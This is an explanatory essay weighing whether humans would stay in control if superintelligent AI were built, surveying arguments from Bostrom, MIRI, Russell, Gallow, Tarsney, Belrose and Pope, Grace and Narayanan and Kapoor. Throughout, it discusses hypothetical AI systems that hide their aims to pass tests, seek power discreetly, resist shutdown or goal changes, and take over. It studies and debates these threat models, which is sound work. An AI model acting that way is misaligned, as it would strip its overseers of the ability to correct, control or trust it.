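# If superhuman AI is built, should we expect humans to stay in control?

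## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and research. Nobody has built it yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes a marked rise in efforts to build it, both at companies founded for the purpose and at established firms such as Meta and Alibaba. The question is whether people would stay in control if one of these efforts succeeded. Human control here means people's lasting ability to set goals for their world, change them, and reliably reach them. This is close to what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls the setting and getting of goals. Loss of control means that people no longer have this ability and have no clear way to recover it, whether machines seized power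 or people gave it away.

The question is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He also said that year that even if humans kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would still "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks 2019).

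I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machines that design better machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" of progress from that point, and thought it would lead to either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The best-known version of the idea is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good wrote that it would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat points out, in a book extract published in Gizmodo, that people who quote this passage usually drop the proviso. They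 also drop the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso is odd because Good expected the method of control to come from the machine itself, so the machine would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so.

In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether doom is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Much of the argument since then has been about how to answer that question.

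### A probability with a condition attached

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. Take someone who gives AI catastrophe this century a 3% chance and superintelligence this century a 10% chance, and who sees no route to catastrophe except through superintelligence. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The general rule is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe, given none) × P(none)

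For this person the second product is zero, so the first must equal 3%. Dividing 3% by 10% gives 30%, so somebody who sounds relaxed about AI, at 3%, still thinks superintelligence would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe.

A second person who also says 3%, but thinks superintelligence is 60% likely, has a conditional probability of 5%. Both people give the same overall chance of catastrophe, but the first thinks catastrophe is six times as likely if superintelligence is built. The overall figure can also change without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be. If the first person reads about fast progress and raises the chance of superintelligence from 10% to 50%, their overall chance of catastrophe rises from 3% to 15%, while the conditional probability stays at 30%. And if one of that person's original three percentage points was meant to cover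 harm from weaker AI, their conditional probability would have been 20%, not 30%.

This is why two common replies, "It will not be built soon" and "today's methods cannot reach it", do not answer the question. Both are claims about how likely superintelligence is. They may be right, and they matter a great deal for deciding how much to worry this year. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) asks separately whether such a machine is possible, whether humans will build it if it is, and how it would arrive and treat people. Answering "no" to the second question does not settle the rest. Amadori and colleagues describe a family of views they call the replacement doctrine, whose holders expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order. Many of these people have never needed an opinion on superintelligence. The International AI Safety Report 2026,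 as Computer Weekly summarised it, found that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios, and that the evidence did not show when or how they would become so. That finding is also about existing systems and includes no estimate for superhuman ones.

The two replies are indirectly relevant. If superintelligence arrives late, people will have more time to prepare. If it requires a method nobody has found yet, lessons from current systems, whether comforting or alarming, will apply less well. Either point could raise or lower the probability that humans stay in control if superhuman AI is built, but that probability still needs to be estimated.

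A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. Suppose a new experiment produces a result that is twice as likely in a world where superintelligence leads to catastrophe as in one where it does not. A person with a prior of 30% should move to about 46%, and a person with a prior of 5% to just under 10%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but they remain far apart. Because there is no superintelligence to observe, direct evidence is scarce, and people's conclusions depend more on their priors than they would in a dispute about, say, a drug trial.

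### Whether the condition is too vague to use

A sceptic can object that "supposing superintelligence exists" is too vague to reason from. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the worry as a question about knowledge: "Can we know the ways of the omniscient?" The objection has force because definitions of superintelligence vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. Amadori and colleagues use a range from surpassing the brightest human minds in every domain to surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for control, because a well-organised government might defeat a system slightly better than the best human strategist, but presumably not one better than all of humanity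 together.

The definitions also specify only a level of ability. They leave open whether the system has aims of its own, whether there is one system or a million, and who built it and how. So any single conditional probability is an average over the kinds of superintelligence a person has in mind. Suppose there are only two kinds, systems that answer questions and then stop, and agents that pursue projects on their own. Someone puts the chance of losing control at 10% for the first kind and 70% for the second. If they think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will be the agent kind, their average is 22%. If they think that chance is 80%, their average rises to 58%, even though their estimate for each kind is the same.

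Some arguments also build the answer into the definition of superintelligence. In the same press release, the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power people could neither understand nor control. But the release defines superintelligence by its performance on cognitive tasks and doesn't mention whether people could understand or control it. Defining superintelligence as "a machine nobody can stop" would settle the question without any evidence, while defining it by ability at intellectual work leaves the question open.

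The objection justifies using wide ranges and stating assumptions, but it doesn't justify calm. If the condition is too vague to support a forecast of disaster, it is also too vague to support a forecast that things will be fine, yet people who raise the objection quite often make that second forecast. Some features of the condition are still concrete enough to work with. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* mentions systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of information in working memory, and join into larger and more effective groups than humans can. We can ask how each of those would affect a human supervisor without knowing anything about the machine's inner life.

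### Staying in control and things going well

People often confuse the question of whether humans stay in control with the question of whether the outcome is good. The term "control problem" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives it a narrow sense, how humans can remain in control of a superintelligent system, and a wide sense, how to make sure the system turns out to be positive as humans see it.

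Alignment is a separate idea, which is the match between an AI system's aims and the intentions of the people it serves. Conitzer illustrates it in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, a philosophical fable about humans who align themselves with ants. A kind zookeeper could take good care of ants by human standards, but these humans go further and do what the ants would want, understood through the ants' own concepts.

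In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, uses two examples to distinguish safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. Employees follow a chief executive's orders, though they may disagree with the executive about nearly everything. Similarly, a system can be safe for people without being under their control, or under their control without sharing their aims. Aguirre doubts that true superintelligence could be controlled at all. He says that if he ran a thousand times faster than his supervisor, he would wait hours or days for each piece of feedback and end up making most decisions himself, even while trying to be a good employee. He concludes that people would probably need alignment to survive. The open letter his institute released in October 2025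 asks for both safety and control. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will happen "safely and controllably", as reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Crossing control with outcome gives four combinations. Here they are with invented probabilities, all supposing that superintelligence exists:

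| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep control** | 35% | 15% |
| **Humans lose control** | 10% | 40% |

*Humans keep control and the outcome is good.* This is I. J. Good's docile machine. It cures diseases and designs power stations, and people can inspect it, redirect it or switch it off when they change their minds.

Humans can keep control of a superhuman AI and the outcome can still be bad, because the person it obeys may use it to do harm. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, raises the case of an operator who does not mind hurting people or destroying society. On a larger scale, Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine, in which the first actor to develop superintelligence keeps it under control and uses it to neutralise every rival's defences. Only some humans are in control in that case, and everyone else may notice little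 difference from a world in which humans have lost control.

*Control lost, good outcome.* The forum post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* gives the example of a Superman who does not want to be accountable to humanity but still helps it as much as he can. People disagree about how good this outcome is. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, imagine machines that are ethically better than humans and gently prevent human lapses, and ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". Someone who counts self-government as part of a good life would move some of this 10% into the next column.

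*Control lost, bad outcome.* Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. According to the Oxford Martin School's report of his account, the machine would use human bodies, homes and food in pursuing that goal.

In this table, the chance of losing control (50%) is close to the chance of a bad outcome (55%) only by coincidence. Someone who thought machines would run things well could put the chance of losing control at 95% and still be cheerful. It is also possible to be sure that humans will stay in control and dread the result. The 30% in the earlier example was a probability of catastrophe, so the same person's probability of losing control might be well above that.

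### What "default" assumes

"Default" has two meanings in this debate. Sometimes it means the assumption that stands until somebody overturns it, as when people assume that a new technology will turn out well unless critics show otherwise. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to putting the burden of proof on critics and wants it placed on those who claim that an aligned superintelligence is possible. But deciding who bears the burden of proof does not establish how likely an outcome is.

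The more useful meaning is the outcome to expect if people make no special effort beyond present practice. Even then, speakers may have different levels of effort in mind. With no safety effort, developers would train for ability and release whatever resulted. Present practice includes some testing, some training towards good behaviour and some rules, under commercial pressure. In a determined world effort, governments and companies might spend heavily on control and hold back systems until the work was done. The same person could put loss of control at 90% with no safety effort, 50% under present practice and 15% with a determined world effort. Two people who both say "15%" therefore disagree if one is assuming present practice and the other a determined world effort.

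Bostrom's own position depends on an assumption about how much effort goes into safety. *Nick Bostrom's “Superintelligence”* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's central argument, describes its thesis as existential catastrophe being "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. But according to the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom also holds that humans have the decisive advantage of moving first, and that they may avert catastrophe if they build an early system whose successors stay aligned with human interests. He thinks catastrophe plausibly follows if that work isn't done. Readers who take this as an unconditional prediction leave out the assumption about effort, much as Good's readers left out his condition about docility.

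People who accept the condition that superhuman AI is built, and answer the question, take three positions. Some expect humans to lose control by default, because a much more capable system with aims even slightly different from ours would have a reason to escape correction and the ability to do so. Others expect humans to stay in control by default, because people design these systems, train them and decide where to use them, and will keep doing so as the systems improve. A third group rejects the premise that control matters most, and thinks the future can go well if the right machines make the large decisions.

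## The case that humans lose control by default

People who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence often begin with gorillas. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but the survival of gorillas depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. People have that power because they are more intelligent, the argument goes, so building something more intelligent than people would put people in the gorillas' position. The full argument has five premises:

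1. Humans direct the fate of gorillas through intelligence, not strength.
2. When a far more capable agent and a weaker one have conflicting aims, the more capable agent tends to get its way.
3. Training does not fix an AI system's aims precisely.
4. Most aims would give a system reasons to gain power and to keep people from stopping it.
5. If a system this capable goes wrong, people may get no second attempt.

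Someone who accepts all five should expect humans to lose control if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods and present levels of care.

The list also assumes that a superintelligence would have aims. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the whole case by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, defends this assumption with the example of the chess program Stockfish. It has no feelings about chess, but it finds moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does. Here, having an aim means only this. MIRI argues that long projects in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, so any system able to complete them will in effect have aims. This argument is convincing for systems that run long projects on their own, but much less so for a system that answers a question and stops.

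### Gorillas and the second species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, called this "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* states the factual claim behind it, that humans are dominant mainly because of their skill at reasoning, planning and doing science. That is broadly right, but a person alone couldn't dominate other species. People did so in large groups that built up tools and knowledge over many generations. A superintelligence would need some equivalent, which it might get by running many copies of itself.

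In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the other conditions for humans losing control in his "second species argument". The argument is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will therefore end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo found the argument plausible and worth taking very seriously, but thought its usual form relied on vague concepts.

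The comparison with gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can end up in charge without planning to. But gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans learned, or have a switch to turn humans off. Humans would have these advantages over an AI they built, and would also decide when to release it, so anyone arguing that humans would lose control by default has to explain why those advantages would fail.

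Russell uses chess to support the claim that the more capable agent gets its way. Programs running on a laptop now beat any human player, and he asks people to picture the world as a larger board on which machines make the better moves. MIRI quotes him as saying that in that game "the assumption is that at some point we will lose". But chess gives both sides equal pieces, and a grandmaster left with a king and one pawn will lose to a decent amateur with a full set. People would also start with an advantage in resources, since they would have the power stations, the armies and the computers.

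MIRI's answer is mostly about speed. As a minimum, it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It still expects the nation to win, by finding ways to need fewer experiments.

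The theory of comparative advantage suggests that a superhuman AI could have reason to trade with humans instead of overpowering them, because even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking over. Once people had cars, they no longer needed horses for transport, and they slaughtered the surplus horses. The case that humans lose control is therefore strong where the AI's aims conflict with ours and it can act freely, but weaker while people still control things it needs.

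Russell does not think defeat is certain. He did tell the US Senate in July 2023 that AI with general human-level ability could bring catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, but his pessimism is about machines that pursue fixed objectives. Much of his book is about a remedy, which is to build machines that remain unsure what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

### What training leaves open

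Developers create a modern AI system by setting up a learning process, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The process produces a neural network, a huge web of numerical connections whose workings nobody fully understands. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which was once a good guide to nourishment but now leads them to junk food. On this view, training will also produce aims that match the developers' intentions in familiar conditions and diverge from them in new ones.

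This can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from a reasonable reward. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, gives small examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One simulated agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

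Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that these errors are far too small to support the conclusion. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. He argues that to threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. He also thinks some famous examples are out of date. Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

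MIRI generally responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. It compares training an AI to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain behaviour has certain results, but does not come to share your wish to survive.

Thorstad's test counts against the older picture, in which a machine does terrible things because it takes an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about which aims would guide a system that could act on a large scale, because he asked the model what it would do and did not observe it acting. There is good evidence that training leaves aims imprecise. The argument that humans lose control by default depends on the stronger claim that training leaves aims wrong enough to threaten human control, which is still disputed.

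### Why power is useful for most goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain power and to keep others from stopping them. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 and in *Superintelligence*.

An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no fear of death. In Russell's words, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because if someone rewrote the goal, it would stop working towards the coffee. Money, information and computing power all make success more likely, and so does the ability to overcome anyone who interferes. The same reasoning applies to other goals, such as proving a theorem.

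Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If intelligence does not bring good goals, and most goals make power useful, then even a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous. One of his examples, which appears in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, is an AI asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

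Bostrom bases his claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome on these two theses, but he makes it cautiously. As the philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom wrote that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument", and he labelled most of his claims as speculative.

### Whether a superintelligence would pursue power

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent going after it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery and would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

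- *Usefulness.* Power would raise the chances of achieving most goals.
- *Pursuit.* Intelligent agents with many different goals are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic pursuit.* They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Usefulness is easy to show, but the argument for losing control depends on catastrophic pursuit.

Gallow uses decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to test whether an agent will pursue something because it is useful. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as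 the other.

When Sia faces a series of choices, Gallow does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and leaving more choices open later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. He judges that the biases he does find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and we have no idea which one an agent prefers. In one position it can bring about A or B, and in another it can bring about any of the three. A third of the time its favourite will be C, so it will choose the wider position. Otherwise its favourite will be available from both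 positions, so it can pick between them at random. Overall, it chooses the wider position two times out of three.

Now suppose that the agent can leave the outcome to chance, with one chance in three for each, or try to take control and choose the outcome itself. Any agent that cares about the result would rather have control, but how much it should risk depends on its goals. Say that a failed attempt ends with people switching it off, which it values at 0. If it values its favourite outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, leaving things to chance is worth a third, and an attempt makes sense whenever it is more than 33% likely to work. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.9 and 0.8, leaving things to chance is worth 0.9, and an attempt makes sense only above 90%. (The numbers are invented, but both cases follow from Tarsney's definitions.)

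Tarsney acknowledges limits to his results. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and rather little about agents in a world with many others, where seizing power is risky.

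This matters because a superintelligence might have that chance. Gallow anticipates this point and replies that we can't assume Sia would have to give up little to gain power, since what counts as a loss depends on what Sia wants, and we don't know what that is. This is partly right, but the risk of failure also counts against seeking power, and greater ability lowers that risk whatever the agent wants.

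An older defence relies on theorems from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards in a large class of simple worlds, the best policy tends to keep options open. These policies tend to avoid being switched off, because the "off" state leads nowhere else. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most ways of assigning rewards would now favour entering Dreamland. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a capable agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, and the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

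Critics disagree about which parts of the instrumental convergence thesis to reject. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow, however, found that rational agents are biased toward preserving their desires, one of the few real biases he identified. He seems to have the better case for agents that plan ahead, because an agent that now wants coffee to arrive tomorrow has a reason now to prevent its goal from changing tonight.

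Some defenders have accepted part of the criticism. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that almost any agent has some reason to avoid human override, concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". A prediction also requires knowing what else the system cares about. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has other values that outweigh the money. An AI system with similar values would leave humans in control, while one without them would weigh only its chance of success. Much of the dispute about instrumental convergence therefore depends on which values training gives the system. Developers could try to train out the tendency to seek power, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing visible attempts might teach a system to seek power discreetly.

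### One attempt or many

Bostrom argues that because we don't know what goals a superintelligence would have, catastrophe is the plausible default. Agar (2016) objects to this inference in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines himself as the machine and defeats one safeguard after another. Agar argues that these exercises show only that we could do little to stop a superintelligence *if* it formed the goal of wiping out humanity. They give us no reason to think that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal.

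MIRI answers the point about ignorance by comparing the situation to a lottery, where someone who knows only that they will either win or lose should not put their chance of winning at 50%. MIRI thinks that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so it regards not knowing the goal as bad news. Agar's first statement is also stronger than Bostrom's argument requires, since a machine that wants our land and electricity could endanger us without having any goal of killing us. But the lottery comparison holds only if developers pick the goal more or less at random. They use training to try to make some goals more likely than others, and Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives.

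Agar also expects people to keep control because he thinks the ability to act in the world will arrive gradually. The first artificial agents will know a great deal but plan badly. For example, a machine that studied the causes of cancer and formed the goal of giving people cancer would soon reveal this goal by recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its makers could correct it. People would get many chances to make such corrections before any system became dangerous. Agar therefore compares the control problem to building a longer-range battery for electric cars, which engineers can expect to achieve by continuing their current work. He contrasts both with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, which nobody knows how to begin doing.

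MIRI thinks the attempts that matter will differ from the earlier ones. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse great power. Similarly, a system that cannot take over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it can. MIRI considers "lay low and act nice" such an obvious strategy that any superintelligence would think of it.

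This reply shows that success with weak systems does not guarantee success with strong ones. It doesn't show that failure is likely, because engineers often apply a method in a new setting without disaster. The main problem is that a system with bad aims would have a reason to pass its tests, so the tests would tend to make it look safer than it is. Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but a trained network's aims are not in lines of code that anyone can find and rewrite. Its makers can change its behavior by retraining it, but they may still not know whether they have changed its aims.

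The belief that there will be no second attempt helps to explain why MIRI is so much more confident than Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's research leaders put the overall chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If they have only extinction from superintelligence in mind, they must think the chance that humans lose control once it exists is at least as high.

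### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends on three claims: the system will pursue its own aims over long periods, training will leave those aims so far from what people intend that human control is an obstacle to achieving them, and the system will be able to defeat whatever people do to stop it. If any of these is false, the argument gives no reason to expect humans to lose control. Someone who gives each claim an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about 51%. To reach MIRI's 90%, they would have to give each claim about 97%.

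Humans could still lose control if other parts of the argument were wrong. Even if the comparison with gorillas is poor history, a system that outplanned every government would be no easier to stop. Even if instrumental convergence is false as a general thesis, people could build one system whose particular aims required power. People could also get many chances to correct their systems and still fail, for example because companies in a hurry trained away the symptoms without changing the aims. The argument does not depend on extinction either, since a system could take control and keep people alive. And if superintelligent systems had no aims of their own, people could still lose control by handing over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

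## The case that humans stay in control by default

Most people who expect humans to stay in control accept that a hostile machine cleverer than all of humanity would be dangerous. But they doubt that ordinary engineering would produce a hostile one, or that cleverness alone would let it take over. They use "by default" to mean under something close to present practice. Some of them expect humans to stay in control even if superintelligence is built. Others think it will never exist, so it is unclear what they would expect if it did.

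### People design, train and sell the systems

People have a great deal of influence over how an AI system turns out, an advantage gorillas lacked when humans evolved. The best-known optimistic case built on this advantage is "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%. The figure excludes deliberate misuse and covers only extinction, so their probability that humans lose control could be higher. But they extend their argument to superhuman AI, so they are optimistic that humans would stay in control if it were built.

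They compare controlling an AI with controlling a person. Parents, schools and governments can change only a small part of what someone sees and hears, and they hope the person learns the right lesson from it. An AI's developers choose all of its training data and decide exactly which behaviour earns a reward. They can test the result in millions of situations, restore an earlier copy if an experiment goes wrong, and try something else without the system remembering. AI researchers also routinely change the network directly, which is equivalent to putting electrodes in a worker's brain to make her more devoted to her job, something no employer is allowed to do.

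Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and alter every number in the network. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each number would affect the system's score, then adjusts all the numbers to improve it. They argue that this leaves little room for a secret plot, because circuitry used for plotting does nothing for the score, so training will tend to repurpose it for something that does. They also think human values must be fairly simple, since children pick them up within a few years. An AI could therefore learn them before it was capable enough to be dangerous, and would then want to help keep itself moral.

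*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) gives a reason to think small errors in what an AI learns would not matter much. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose values lacked just one component of ours, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. If AI systems learn values from examples as well as they learn faces, their values might differ from yours about as much as another person's do.

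Buyers' preference for predictable systems gives developers another reason to build obedient ones. Grace argues that if a company can't tell what an AI system will do, it has reason to use people with simpler tools instead, even if the system would do the job slightly better. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects demand for what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which push towards a result without looking for new ways to reach it. For example, a robot could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of reflexes, and nothing in those reflexes would lead it to improve itself or take over the electricity supply.

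Critics accept that developers have this access but doubt how much control it gives them. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* objects that having a network's numbers is very far from understanding the network, and that research into this is slow. Byrnes observes that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without the brain erasing it. A defender could answer that gradient descent is much more thorough than any process in the brain. But gradient descent improves the score, and a system that hides its aims, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do, can score as well as a sincere one. Plotting would use some of the network's circuitry, so training would push against it somewhat, but nobody knows whether that pressure would be strong enough to remove it in a superhuman system.

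Byrnes also expects future systems to keep learning after their release, so a system in use would no longer be quite the one that passed the tests. Developers could let it learn during testing, but they couldn't show it everything it will later learn from. Pressure from buyers is also limited, because buyers can reject only the disobedience they notice. They may also put up with harm that falls on other people, so Grace thinks the market will probably supply more independent systems than would be good for society.

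Belrose and Pope argue that people could control AI far beyond all humans together because each generation of controllable AIs would help them control the next. They see no reason for this to stop at human level. Their argument addresses what happens if superhuman AI is built, because it doesn't require anyone to keep AI weak. But it does require each generation to pass on the aims people intended. Stopping each new generation from doing harm while people extract useful work from it isn't enough, since the whole chain could then consist of systems waiting for a task too difficult for people to check. Small failure rates also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the right aims, ten steps have about a 90% chance, while at 95% per step the chance falls to about 60%. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody finds and repairs an error later.) Justifying a risk estimate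 as low as 1% requires explaining why the steps would be so reliable, or why people would catch the failures.

### Whether intelligence brings power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and rely on separating them into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A machine might know how to build a power station, for example, and still need land, money, permits and someone to pour the concrete.

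Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the core view that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that people can intervene at many steps between a new ability and its effects on society. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. They conclude that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so needs no scientific breakthrough and does not seem especially hard.

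The controls they have in mind are mostly familiar from other kinds of engineering. An online summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification, none of which requires the system to have good intentions. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when something goes outside set limits. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires, so that a program for scheduling hospital appointments can't also transfer the hospital's money. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

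Grace supports the distinction by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob has more power because he inherited the knowledge and tools of a huge society and can trade with its members. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, did not make the remaining work quick. Even in modern society, Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. An AI system might have no property, vote or wages, and its owners would keep the proceeds of its work.

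People would also have AI tools. Grace notes that an AI agent making art would have been far faster than an artist working in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. If the gap between independent AI systems and people with the best available tools stayed small, people would lose influence slowly, if at all, and would have time to respond.

These comparisons are good evidence that a system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would not quickly rule the world. Grace intends them that way, since by "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. MIRI imagines a nation of very fast scientists, which might be able to replace the Manhattan Project even though a single von Neumann could not. Grace also guesses that AI systems would beat people at absorbing recorded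 knowledge and at coordinating with one another, the two advantages that separate Bob from Alice.

Withholding power from AI also works only as long as people keep doing it. In the world Grace imagines, AI systems own nothing and everyone treats them with suspicion, but they are very persuasive speakers, so there is a constant risk that somebody will hand them power. People may also hand it over without being persuaded, because the AI's advice is good. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. The executives could still refuse the advice in theory, but they would have little basis for refusing if they could no longer tell good advice from bad.

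Some points Kapoor and Narayanan make in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter complicate their position. They point out that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold back attackers who misuse AI. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that rival states can match the leading systems within months. They are writing about human attackers, and they argue for strengthening defences throughout society instead of trying to keep dangerous systems out of people's hands. But slow adoption wouldn't hold back a superintelligence acting against its owners either. And if many groups could build one, all of them would have to restrict what it can access.

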